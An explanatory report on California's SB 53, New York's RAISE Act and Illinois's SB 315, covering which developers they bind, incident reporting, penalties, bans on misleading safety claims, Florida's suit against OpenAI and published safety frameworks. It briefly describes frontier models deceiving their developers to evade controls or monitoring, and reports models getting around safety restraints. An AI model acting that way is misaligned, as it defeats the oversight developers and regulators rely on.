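# How frontier AI safety laws affect non-technical departments and the companies that use the models

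## Whom the frontier AI laws bind and whom they leave out

Frontier AI safety laws regulate the companies that train the most powerful general-purpose AI models. The laws aim to lower the odds of a mass-casualty attack or a billion-dollar accident, mostly through disclosure. A developer has to publish how it manages these dangers and report serious incidents to the state. Three US states have passed such laws. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) and most of Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027.

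Few companies train models that large, but many people work with them. A developer employs press officers who describe its models' safety, salespeople who answer customers' questions about it, and support agents who are the first to read alarming emails. Banks, hospitals and software companies rent the developer's models or build products on them. None of the three laws places a safety duty on these downstream firms.

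All three laws derive from one California text. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, and convened a working group. SB 53 then incorporated the group's recommendations. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for legislators, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), amendments narrowed the bill further to meet opponents' concerns. They raised the revenue threshold for the heaviest duties from $100 million to $500 million, dropped a plan for independent audits from 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

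New York went through a similar process after its law was signed. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 while complaining that it lacked "adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed a rewritten version on March 27, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amended act replaced a test based on computing power with a revenue test identical to California's. The new version also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, so a first violation can cost $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one $3 million instead of $30 million. Some law-firm alerts from as late as summer 2026 still describe the old thresholds, so a summary's date doesn't reliably show which version it covers.

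Illinois passed its law last and with the least disagreement. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists votes of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on July 6, 2026. It includes the kind of audit that California had dropped.

### Who counts as a frontier developer

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) integer or floating-point operations, which are individual calculations. A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained a frontier model or begun to train one. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year,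 so a small laboratory can count as large because of its parent company's revenue.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same two numbers. New York's Act covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, which is not much of a limit for a model sold over the internet. SB 53 has no equivalent clause, and Morrison Foerster think the law may reach developers based outside California.

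The New York, California and Illinois laws all define a frontier developer by whether it has trained a frontier model. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine advises that, under New York's law, a company that only uses, licenses or hosts other developers' models, or builds applications on them, is not a frontier developer. A retailer with $100 billion in sales that runs all its customer service on a rented model is outside all three laws, provided it has never trained a frontier model itself.

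Under the state laws, a frontier developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party, such as a customer, and the resulting duties fall on the developer. The term can mislead because, in everyday business English, a company "deploys" AI when it rolls a tool out to its staff.

The laws are hardest to apply to a company that modifies someone else's model. Computing power used for fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, counts toward the 10^26 total along with the original training run, so a fine-tuned model can meet the threshold even if the company that fine-tuned it did little of the training. California and New York exclude most such companies by defining a developer as a person that "has used, or intends to use" computing power on that scale. An insurer that adjusts a licensed model on its own claims records uses a tiny fraction of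 that amount. Illinois's wording is a little looser, since it covers anyone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets" the threshold, but the likeliest reading gives the same result. A software company that put an enormous amount of extra training into a borrowed model would need to ask its lawyers whether it counts as a frontier developer.

The set of developers that California's SB 53 covers may also change. The law requires the California Department of Technology to recommend, by January 1, 2027 and every year after, whether to update the definitions, according to the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. An earlier draft of the bill would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Under the enacted law, the department can only advise, and the Legislature would have to make any change.

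### Which harms the laws cover

The narrow definition of catastrophic risk helps determine what the duties cover. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

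The exclusions cover information that anyone could find in much the same form elsewhere, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to that harm. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

These laws address catastrophic risks, so they don't cover most of what goes wrong when an ordinary business uses AI. A hiring tool that screens out older applicants may be illegal, and a support chatbot that invents a refund policy may cost its owner money, but these problems fall under discrimination, consumer and contract law. The New York and Illinois statutes expressly leave duties under other law in place.

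A critical safety incident is the event a developer has to report. There are four kinds:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

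Only the last can occur before any harm has occurred. According to the California committee's analysis, legislators narrowed the bill in part by limiting certain categories to events that cause injury. A theft of model weights that hurts nobody is a serious security failure, but on its own it is not reportable under these definitions. The whistleblower chapter of California law is broader. Under the California Legislature's *Labor Code section 1107*, stolen weights count if they lead to property damage, and the model need not be a frontier model.

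### Duties, deadlines and penalties

The laws require two main public documents. In a frontier AI framework, a large frontier developer explains how it manages catastrophic risk, and it must follow the framework once it is published. A transparency report accompanies each new or substantially modified model and states the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also include summaries of their risk assessments. Many developers already issue a system card with a model, which describes its abilities, tests and safeguards. This card can serve as the transparency report if it contains the required information.

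| | California (SB 53) | New York (amended RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Frontier AI framework (large developers) | Publish, follow, review yearly | Publish, follow, review yearly | Publish, follow, review yearly, from 2028 |
| Transparency report (all frontier developers) | By the model's release | By the model's release | By the model's release |
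| Critical safety incident report (all frontier developers) | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of determining that one occurred, or of learning facts that support a reasonable belief | Within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury (all frontier developers) | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority |
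| Summary of risks from the developer's own use of its models (large developers) | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Every three months, or on a schedule the state agrees to | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Ownership and contact statement (large developers) | None | Renew every two years | Renew every year |
| Independent audit (large developers) | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
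| Whistleblower provisions | Yes | No | Yes |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General |
| Who sues for civil penalties | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Maximum civil penalty (large developers only) | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
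| Missing or false ownership statement | Not applicable | $1,000 a day | $1,000 a day |

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report, report incidents and be truthful in any statements about catastrophic risk. But California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* imposes civil penalties only on large frontier developers, and the main penalty clauses in New York and Illinois have the same limit. Davis Wright Tremaine lists New York's fines among the provisions for all frontier developers, which is broader than the statute. A well-funded start-up with a frontier model and little revenue therefore has legal duties but currently faces no civil penalty under these clauses for ignoring them.

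The daily fine for a missing ownership statement has looser wording. It covers "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model" without the required filing, and neither New York nor Illinois defines "large frontier model". Running a chatbot on a rented model could be read as operating one, but the fine probably doesn't apply to companies that do this, because only large frontier developers have to file the statement.

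The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for companies that place general-purpose models on the European market. These companies must give technical information to businesses that build on their models, which none of the three state laws directly requires.

### How the duties travel

The frontier AI statutes affect marketing staff and customers as well as developers, most directly through employment. American courts generally treat what employees say and learn in the course of their jobs as the company's own statements and knowledge. SB 53 bars a frontier developer from making materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a sales presentation can contain one as easily as a technical paper can.

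In New York and Illinois, the 72-hour deadline for reporting a critical safety incident can start running once the developer learns facts that would support a reasonable belief that one has happened. If a support agent is the first to see those facts, in a customer's message, the developer may have learned them at that moment, but none of the three statutes specifies whose knowledge counts. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine advises developers to build procedures that can tell a technical bug from a critical safety incident in time to meet the deadline, though the statute doesn't prescribe a method.

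Some of the required work is office work. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a transparency report to include a way for an ordinary person to contact the developer, so someone has to read the messages. The report must also list the release date, supported languages and intended uses, which a product or marketing team often decides. New York and Illinois require three named contacts for government inquiries. Illinois's auditors will assess internal controls, the routine checks that show whether a company does what it has published. If any of this goes wrong, the state pursues the company, and the employee who made the mistake faces at most discipline from the employer.

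Contracts bind customers to the developer's rules. A developer must publish the general restrictions on a model's use, but publication alone does not bind the buyer. The buyer accepts a usage policy, which sets out what customers may not do with the model, and a flow-down clause may require the buyer to impose the same terms on its own customers. A buyer that breaks these terms can lose access to the model or face a contract claim, but the Attorney General cannot seek a penalty from it under these laws. The developer has a legal reason to enforce its terms, because if it promises in its framework to restrict certain uses and does not, it may have failed to follow the framework, which can cost a large developer $1 million.

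Publication requirements also affect people who have no contract with a developer. Once every large developer has to publish a framework and a risk summary, a purchasing department can ask for these documents, compare them and include questions about them in its vendor forms, though no state law requires it to. The documents will have gaps because developers may redact trade secrets and security details. Developers must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those same concerns allow.

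All three states must set up a channel for the public to report critical safety incidents, so a company that uses a model may report one but is not required to. New York's Act also leaves a large frontier developer free to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" caused the harm. This clause creates no new liability for the developer's customers, but it gives them a reason to keep records of how they used the model.

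### Federal pressure on the state laws

President Trump has been trying to block state AI laws since before New York amended its own. His December 2025 executive order, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence", directs federal agencies to challenge state laws that they judge to impede a "minimally burdensome national standard". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thought the New York and California laws could be prime targets. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, however, and California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026.

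In March 2026 the White House followed with a National Policy Framework for AI, which calls for federal law to preempt, or override, state AI laws, including those on "AI development". The framework was a proposal and did not suspend any duties under state laws. Hochul signed New York's amendments the same month, and Illinois legislators passed their bill in May.

The most detailed plan came from the House, where Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on June 4, 2026. The draft is 269 pages long, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), and would preempt state laws on AI model development for three years. It would also create federal requirements for frontier models. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026)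 identifies these as the provisions that matter most to many developers and the businesses that use their models. Trahan had faced considerable pushback over preemption, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026), and a safety group objected that the plan did too little about advanced AI. Axios reported that the White House, by contrast, was sceptical of any approach with strict requirements for companies.

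How much of SB 53 would survive depends on how the draft bill separates development from deployment. The draft, as quoted in The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*, would stop states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, but would spare state laws on activities "occurring upon or after the deployment" of one. A framework that governs testing before release looks like regulation of development. The rules on transparency reports and incidents seem more likely to survive, because the reports are due at deployment and most reportable incidents would probably happen later. The ban on misleading statements could fall on either side. State laws on how businesses use AI, which bind downstream firms directly, would mostly survive. Usage policies would also still bind customers by contract, even if the statute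 behind them became unenforceable.

None of this was law when the draft appeared. The legal research group LawAI pointed out that it was a discussion draft, which its sponsors had circulated to gather reactions and had not yet introduced. In July a narrower bill reached the House. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) described it as a stand-alone measure drawn from the larger draft, with audits and transparency reports for frontier developers. By mid-September members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). In November *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, still described the federal government as grappling with the questions that California had begun to answer. A developer preparing for January 1, 2027 has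 to plan around the state deadlines.

### Three state laws as a national standard

The states may have settled much of the matter while Congress debates it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that California, New York and Illinois have created a de facto national compliance standard. A developer releases the same model across the country and publishes one system card and one framework for it, so customers in the other 47 states can read the same documents it uses to comply with these three states' laws.

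Some of the politicians involved wanted this outcome. Illinois modelled its bill on the other two to further a national standard, which lawmakers felt the federal government had failed to provide, according to CBS News' *Pritzker signs new Illinois law creating accountability for artificial intelligence developers*. "Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation," Pritzker said at the signing, Capitol News Illinois reported.

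Other lawyers stress the differences between the three statutes, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls the result an "emerging patchwork". The differences do add administrative work, since a large developer will file with three agencies, renew its ownership statement on two different schedules and pay for an audit that only Illinois requires. But these rules mostly don't conflict. A company that reports within 72 hours has also met California's 15-day limit, and one that passes an Illinois audit breaks no rule in New York. The case for a national standard is stronger for the definitions and published documents than for the filings, because customers don't see the filings.

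Each law also allows a state agency to designate an equivalent federal standard for incident reporting, which a developer may then follow instead of the state's rules. Illinois will accept a federal standard only if it also requires independent audits. Until such a standard exists, New York's requirements are the most likely to diverge from the other two states', because its new office can add reporting and publication requirements by regulation, while California's agency has no comparably broad power.

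## California's ban on misleading safety statements and the work of marketing staff

Few customers read a frontier AI framework or a system card, and most learn about a model from launch posts, interviews and sales calls that marketing, press and sales staff prepare. A clause of California's SB 53, section 22757.12(e) of the Business and Professions Code, applies to this material. It bars a frontier developer from making any "materially false or misleading statement" about the catastrophic risks its models pose or how it manages them. A large frontier developer also may not make such a statement about whether it has implemented or complied with its framework. The ban exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances.

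### Who is bound, and what counts as a statement

The ban applies to the frontier developer, not to the employee or advertising agency that wrote a false line. Once the developer publishes the line, it becomes the developer's statement. A downstream firm that advertises its app as "built on the world's safest model" isn't covered because it isn't a frontier developer. But if the developer supplied that slogan in a kit for its partners, the developer has probably made the statement too.

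SB 53 doesn't define "statement", but the neighbouring provisions suggest a broad meaning. The Legislature named documents where it wanted to regulate them. For example, developers must publish a transparency report on their website, and they may redact "documents" they publish to comply with the section. The ban on misleading statements isn't limited to documents. On its plain wording, it covers an advertisement, a slide in a sales deck, a recruiter's pitch, a chief executive's podcast interview and an executive's post about the company's models, and the statement need not be public. Vendor questionnaires deserve particular care because a salesperson's answers are specific and in writing, and the customer keeps them.

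A developer could argue for a narrower reading, because the clause is in the middle of a section about published documents. It could also invoke the First Amendment. American courts let states punish misleading commercial speech but protect political and scientific speech much more strongly, and an executive who talks about AI risk may be doing all three. California's courts have defined commercial speech broadly. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the state's Supreme Court held that Nike's press releases and letters about conditions in its suppliers' factories were commercial speech, because Nike was making factual claims about its own operations to potential customers to promote sales. A launch interview about how a company tests its model fits that description fairly well, but an essay by its chief executive on whether governments should slow AI down does not.

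### False, misleading and material

A statement can mislead even if every word is true. For example, "Outside experts tested our model for biological risks" would mislead readers if the experts had found serious problems. In *Omnicare* (2015), a securities case, the US Supreme Court held that an opinion can also mislead when the speaker leaves out known facts that undercut it. A court could apply the same reasoning to "we believe the risk is low".

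Exaggerating a danger can also break the rule. A press officer who overstates a model's hacking ability to make it look powerful is making a false statement about catastrophic risk, as is one who understates it.

SB 53 doesn't define "materially". In consumer and securities law, a fact is usually material if a reasonable person would consider it important to a decision. A wrong date for a safety test would rarely matter to anyone. Whether outside evaluators took part might matter a great deal to a hospital's purchasing department but very little to someone who wants help with a wedding speech, and the clause doesn't specify which of them to use as the standard.

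The ban covers only statements about catastrophic risk, the management of that risk, or the framework. It does not cover claims about accuracy, privacy, bias or children's wellbeing, or claims about a rival's model.

To qualify for the exception, a statement must be both reasonable and made in good faith. A marketer who sincerely believes a claim but never opened the system card has acted in good faith, though perhaps not reasonably. An executive who repeats a reassuring claim after seeing a test result that contradicts it has not acted in good faith, even if the claim sounds plausible. The case is harder when a press officer honestly writes something that the safety team knows is wrong. Courts often attribute employees' knowledge to their employer, so a developer can't count on its spokesperson's ignorance.

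### Penalties in the three states

The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), a summary for the Senate's final vote, lists unlawful statements among the violations for which a large frontier developer can face a civil penalty based on severity. Smaller frontier developers must also obey the ban but do not face this penalty.

California's Unfair Competition Law may still apply to a smaller developer's false statements. It prohibits any "unlawful" business practice, and courts have long let plaintiffs use it to enforce other statutes. The Attorney General could try to sue a small developer under that law for up to $2,500 per violation.

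Enforcement also depends on whether the state has enough staff. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses, California's Department of Justice expected to need eight positions in its Consumer Protection Section, at about $2 million a year, and told legislators it could not carry out the law without new money. That estimate probably overstates the need, because it included reviewing incident reports, a job the final law gave to the Office of Emergency Services.

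New York and Illinois have similar bans. The biggest difference for a marketing department is that the maximum penalty in both states rises from $1 million to $3 million after a first violation, while California's stays at $1 million. A false line in a national campaign could cost a large developer $3 million if each state treated it as one first violation, or up to $7 million if the developer had already broken both the New York and Illinois laws. It is unclear whether a slogan that runs in 40 advertisements counts as one violation or 40. Illinois does not require a framework until 2028, so claims about complying with one will matter there mostly from that year.

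### Five lines from an invented launch

Suppose Larkfield, an imaginary large frontier developer, releases a frontier model called Tern. According to the system card, two outside laboratories spent ten days testing whether Tern could help someone make a biological weapon. Tern gave some useful help but stayed below the danger level in Larkfield's framework. The framework also requires a cybersecurity test before release, and staff finished it two days late. The transparency report lists coding and office work as intended uses and rules out unsupervised control of power, water or hospital systems. The marketing team drafts five lines.

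| Draft line | Does the ban apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Independent experts confirmed that Tern cannot help anyone build a biological weapon." | Covered | This is a factual claim about a catastrophic risk. It is false, because the laboratories found that Tern gave some help. |
| "We completed every step of our safety framework before launch." | Covered | This is a claim about compliance with the framework. It is false, because the cybersecurity test was late. |
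| "Tern is the safest AI model ever made." | Arguable | It names no risk and sounds like a boast, but the context could tie it to catastrophic risk. |
| "Let Tern run your water plant overnight. Nobody needs to watch." | Arguable | It is mainly a claim about ability, but it implies that a serious accident or attack is unlikely. |
| "Tern keeps teenagers safe while they study." | Not covered | Harm to individual teenagers is not a catastrophic risk. Consumer law applies instead. |

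"Covered" means only that the ban applies, and a true statement on the same subject would be lawful. Larkfield could replace the first line with "Two outside laboratories tested Tern for biological-weapons risk, and it stayed below the danger level in our framework." The new line is duller and still slightly favorable to the company, because it omits the help that Tern did give. A careful reviewer would add a link to the system card.

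The bill's supporters knew about the temptation to present a test result as a promise. A coalition letter reproduced by the Office of Senate Floor Analyses quotes the governor's working group, which warned that pre-release evaluations "may be interpreted (potentially undesirably) as safety assurances".

The second line may be harder to check than it looks, because frameworks often leave room for judgment about what a step requires. The dispute over OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.3-Codex was about whether the company had followed its own framework.

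Courts usually treat a line like the third as puffery, a boast that no reasonable buyer would take as fact. "Safest ever" would probably pass as puffery on a billboard, but a salesperson who says it to a bank that has asked about cyberattacks is answering a factual question.

### When the copy contradicts the transparency report

The line about the water plant is also a problem because Larkfield's own transparency report rules that use out. A marketing campaign is another public record of what the developer intends, so if it contradicts the report, a regulator may ask which one is true.

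An advertisement that contradicts the report breaks the ban on misleading statements only if it is connected to catastrophic risk. But it could also be evidence that the report was wrong. A company that spends heavily on selling its model to water utilities intends them to use it, and a report that leaves this out is arguably incomplete. A large developer can owe a penalty for publishing a report that does not comply. The utility might also point to the advertisement if Larkfield later accused it of breaking the usage policy.

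These contradictions can easily arise by accident. An advertising agency may finish a campaign weeks before launch, while the safety team is still testing the model and editing its restrictions. The agency may then never hear about a late change to the system card.

SB 53 doesn't require anyone to review copy before publication. A developer that wanted to be able to show good faith and reasonableness could check:

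- whether each factual claim about risk matches a passage in the system card for the same version of the model;
- whether words such as "cannot", "proven" and "eliminates" go further than the test did;
- whether the use shown appears among the intended uses and breaks none of the restrictions;
- whether someone responsible for the framework has confirmed, in writing, any claim to have followed it;
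- whether the claim depends on evidence that the developer redacted, since it must keep the unredacted version for five years and a regulator may later ask for it;
- which older pages, decks and sales scripts need correcting when a test result or the framework changes.

The reviewer should keep the draft, the supporting passage and the name of whoever approved it. Advertisers in medicine and finance already work this way. Executives' interviews are harder to control, though a press officer can prepare approved answers. Separate whistleblower rules determine how far the law protects an employee who objects to a claim and is overruled.

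### Florida's suit against OpenAI

General consumer-protection law covers much of what SB 53 leaves out, including bad advice and danger to a single child. Every state has such laws, and they can apply to a company that uses a model as easily as to the developer. Florida is now using its law against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier sued five OpenAI entities and their chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026. His *Complaint* (2026) opens with a quotation from OpenAI's web page for parents, followed by the words "Not so." Four of its ten counts are brought under the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. The others include negligence, defective design, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. Florida alleges that ChatGPT has helped mass shooters, encouraged suicide and collected young children's data without their parents' consent.

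Much of the evidence came from marketing and communications staff. Florida cites a LinkedIn post with the line "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default", a campaign that shows ChatGPT helping to run a 2,000-acre farm, social media posts about managing one's health, a product blog post and a help centre page. It also cites Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". The state's main deception claims are that OpenAI falsely presented ChatGPT as safe, adequately tested and able to carry out complex tasks. Florida also counts the chatbot's use of "I" and emotional language as a false representation that it has human characteristics, which would make what a model tells a customer about itself a statement by the company.

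Florida's definition of deception is wider than California's clause in that it covers any "representation, omission, or practice" likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, so the state can challenge the advertisements for failing to mention that ChatGPT makes mistakes. The penalty is up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and a violation is wilful if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. At that rate, a hundred violations would equal SB 53's $1 million maximum for one. Florida also wants to hold Altman personally liable, which SB 53's penalty clause does not provide for, but it has not sued any marketing staff.

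Some of these allegations look stronger than others. "Safe by default" is a fairly specific promise to parents, while "Ph.D. level experts" is closer to puffery. Florida cites a study that found errors in about 45% of chatbots' answers about world events as evidence that ChatGPT is unreliable. But the study covered several companies' products and is weak evidence of how well ChatGPT keeps a farm's records.

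OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the public wants assurance about the safety of AI development, and that this "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves", according to Walker and Lotz (2026), in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*. He added that OpenAI wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry. He did not say in either remark whether the advertisements were true.

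OpenAI's legal arguments are clearer in three other suits, over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It argued there that chatbots aren't liable when criminals use factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. The second argument could help against Florida's two product-liability counts, but it would help less against the deception count because the state's consumer law covers services as well as goods.

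The rulings reported so far concern procedure. OpenAI moved the case to federal court, where it went to Judge Aileen Cannon, as WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026) reported in July. Florida had drafted its complaint to keep the case in state court, by citing the federal law on children's online privacy only as evidence of unfair practices and disclaiming any federal claim. In September the judge held that the federal court lacked jurisdiction and returned the case to state court, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026).

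Uthmeier then asked for a temporary injunction on September 28. It would stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, reliability and accuracy, keep minors off the service, and bar the company from developing new models without independent guardrails, according to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026). The first request would affect marketing staff most directly, though the last drew most of the attention. Under such an order, a careless advertisement could put the company in contempt of court. No ruling on the motion had been reported by the end of November 2026.

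The attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed with coordinated suits on October 14. Their main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states' evidence includes the age rating that OpenAI chose for its app and an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research. They also cite the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, which had already prompted inquiries from attorneys general. Texas sued the same month (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*). None of these states has a frontier AI law, and a developer that checked its marketing copy only against SB 53 would have missed most of what they are suing over.

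The Federal Trade Commission enforces a similar national ban on deceptive practices. In August 2025 it finalized an order against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The Commission alleged that the detector was 53% accurate on general content. The next month it opened an inquiry, ordering seven companies, including OpenAI, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and what they tell parents about the risks. It did not accuse those companies of wrongdoing, and neither matter concerned catastrophic risk.

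### Does the ban reward silence?

A large developer can face a $1 million penalty for a false statement about catastrophic risk, but no penalty for leaving the statement out. A cautious lawyer might therefore tell the marketing team to delete every mention of the subject and researchers to stop blogging about it. The public would then learn less about the dangers from the people who know most about them, even though the law is meant to promote disclosure.

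The good-faith exception is meant to prevent this. A researcher who honestly reports a test result and its limits faces little legal risk, even if later work proves the result wrong. But the exception protects a company only after someone has judged the statement reasonable, so a lawyer who wants certainty will still prefer to delete it.

SB 53's compulsory disclosures answer the objection better. A large developer can leave risk out of its advertisements, but it must publish its framework and summaries of its risk assessments, though it can redact parts of them. Smaller frontier developers don't have to publish these summaries, so they can say almost nothing about catastrophic risk, but they have less reason to fear speaking because they face no penalty under SB 53 for a false statement. The objection is strongest for voluntary remarks by large developers' staff, such as interviews and research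 posts between launches, which the compulsory documents don't replace.

Florida's case suggests that the greater pressure may come from other laws. Its September motion relies heavily on OpenAI's own accounts of models that got around safety restraints, according to Walker and Lotz, and treats the company's public support for stricter controls as an endorsement of the injunction. SB 53's good-faith exception doesn't protect OpenAI in that case, and staying silent wouldn't either, since Florida is also suing over warnings the company left out.

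## Published safety frameworks, the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute and Illinois's audits

California's SB 53 requires each large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework. It leaves most of the content to the developer, and doesn't prescribe any safety tests or set a level of danger at which a company must hold a model back. But if a company writes in its framework that it tests every model for hacking ability before release, California can penalize it for skipping the test, whereas before 2026 the company would have risked mainly embarrassment.

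The arrangement also gives a developer a reason to promise little. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, described the law's minimum as "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Developers can also change their promises later, even to weaker ones. A large developer must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days of a material change.

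### Ten topics and the departments behind them

SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the developer approaches ten topics. It doesn't assign them to departments, so the second column below is an estimate of who would have to do the work.

| Required topic | Departments probably involved |
|---|---|
| Using national, international and industry standards | Policy, legal, safety research |
| Setting thresholds for dangerous abilities | Safety research |
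| Applying safeguards based on test results | Engineering, product, the team that enforces the usage policy |
| Reviewing tests and safeguards before release or extensive internal use | Senior executives, safety research, product, marketing |
| Using outside assessors | Purchasing, legal, safety research |
| Updating the framework | Legal, compliance, web publishing |
| Securing unreleased model weights | Security, IT, personnel |
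| Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents | Security, support, press, legal |
| Internal governance that ensures staff carry out these processes | Compliance, personnel, the board's staff |
| Managing risks from the developer's own use of its models | IT, research, any department that uses unreleased models |

The decision to deploy involves more people than the safety team. Product managers choose a release date, marketing staff book advertising around it, and salespeople mention it to customers. If the framework promises that a committee will review the test results before deployment, all of them need to know that the date is provisional. A salesperson who gives a customer early access before the committee meets may have deployed the model, unless the customer received it mainly for research or evaluation.

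Incident response similarly depends on people outside the security team. A company can promise a quick investigation in its framework, but a support agent who doesn't recognize a warning sign will close the ticket, and a press officer may hear about a problem from a reporter before any engineer knows about it.

Internal governance is the least technical topic and probably creates the most office work. A developer has to describe how it makes sure the rest of the framework is carried out. In practice, someone has to assign each task to a named person, train that person, arrange holiday cover and keep proof that the work was done. Personnel and compliance departments usually run such systems, though few of their staff would say they work on AI safety.

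### What the developers have promised

OpenAI has two frameworks. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is older and more detailed, and its current version dates from April 2025, before SB 53 passed. OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework* on May 28, 2026, and designates it as its frontier AI framework under California law. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the *Preparedness Framework* the "foundation" of its approach and said it included practices beyond what the law requires.

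The older document explains who approves a launch. A group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and may do so without the group. A board committee can review that decision, but only the full board can reverse it. The executives whom the group advises appoint its members to one-year terms.

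Under the same document, anyone at OpenAI can report a suspected violation of the framework, and the company promises to track and investigate it. Employees can also ask for a summary of a model's test results and the group's recommendation, except for highly sensitive material. A copywriter who doubts a safety claim could use the summary to check it. This access goes beyond what SB 53 requires.

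The *Frontier Governance Framework* is more specific about legal staff. It puts the legal department in charge of updates and lists the officers who may propose them, including the general counsel, the chief compliance officer and the chief information security officer. It also promises "ongoing legal and compliance reviews" of whether the company follows the framework. It promises regular training for employees and contractors too, but this appears under insider threats and seems to concern security.

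Neither document assigns tasks to marketing, sales or communications staff. The newer framework mentions support once, when OpenAI lists support tickets among the ways it might detect a safety incident, along with notices from regulators or the press. A separate incident plan covers what happens after detection, but the framework doesn't promise to train support agents to recognize such tickets. The *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which the AI evaluation group METR wrote for an imaginary developer, is fuller, with separate sections on defining responsibilities, allocating resources and promoting "a healthy risk culture".

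The two OpenAI documents differ most in what they require once a model reaches a danger threshold. In the *Preparedness Framework*, a model with "High" hacking ability needs several kinds of safeguard, and at the "Critical" level OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate ones. The *Frontier Governance Framework* repeats both thresholds almost word for word, as Tier 2 and Tier 3, but attaches neither requirement. Instead, it has a general rule that OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels. A breach of that rule would be much harder for an outsider to prove.

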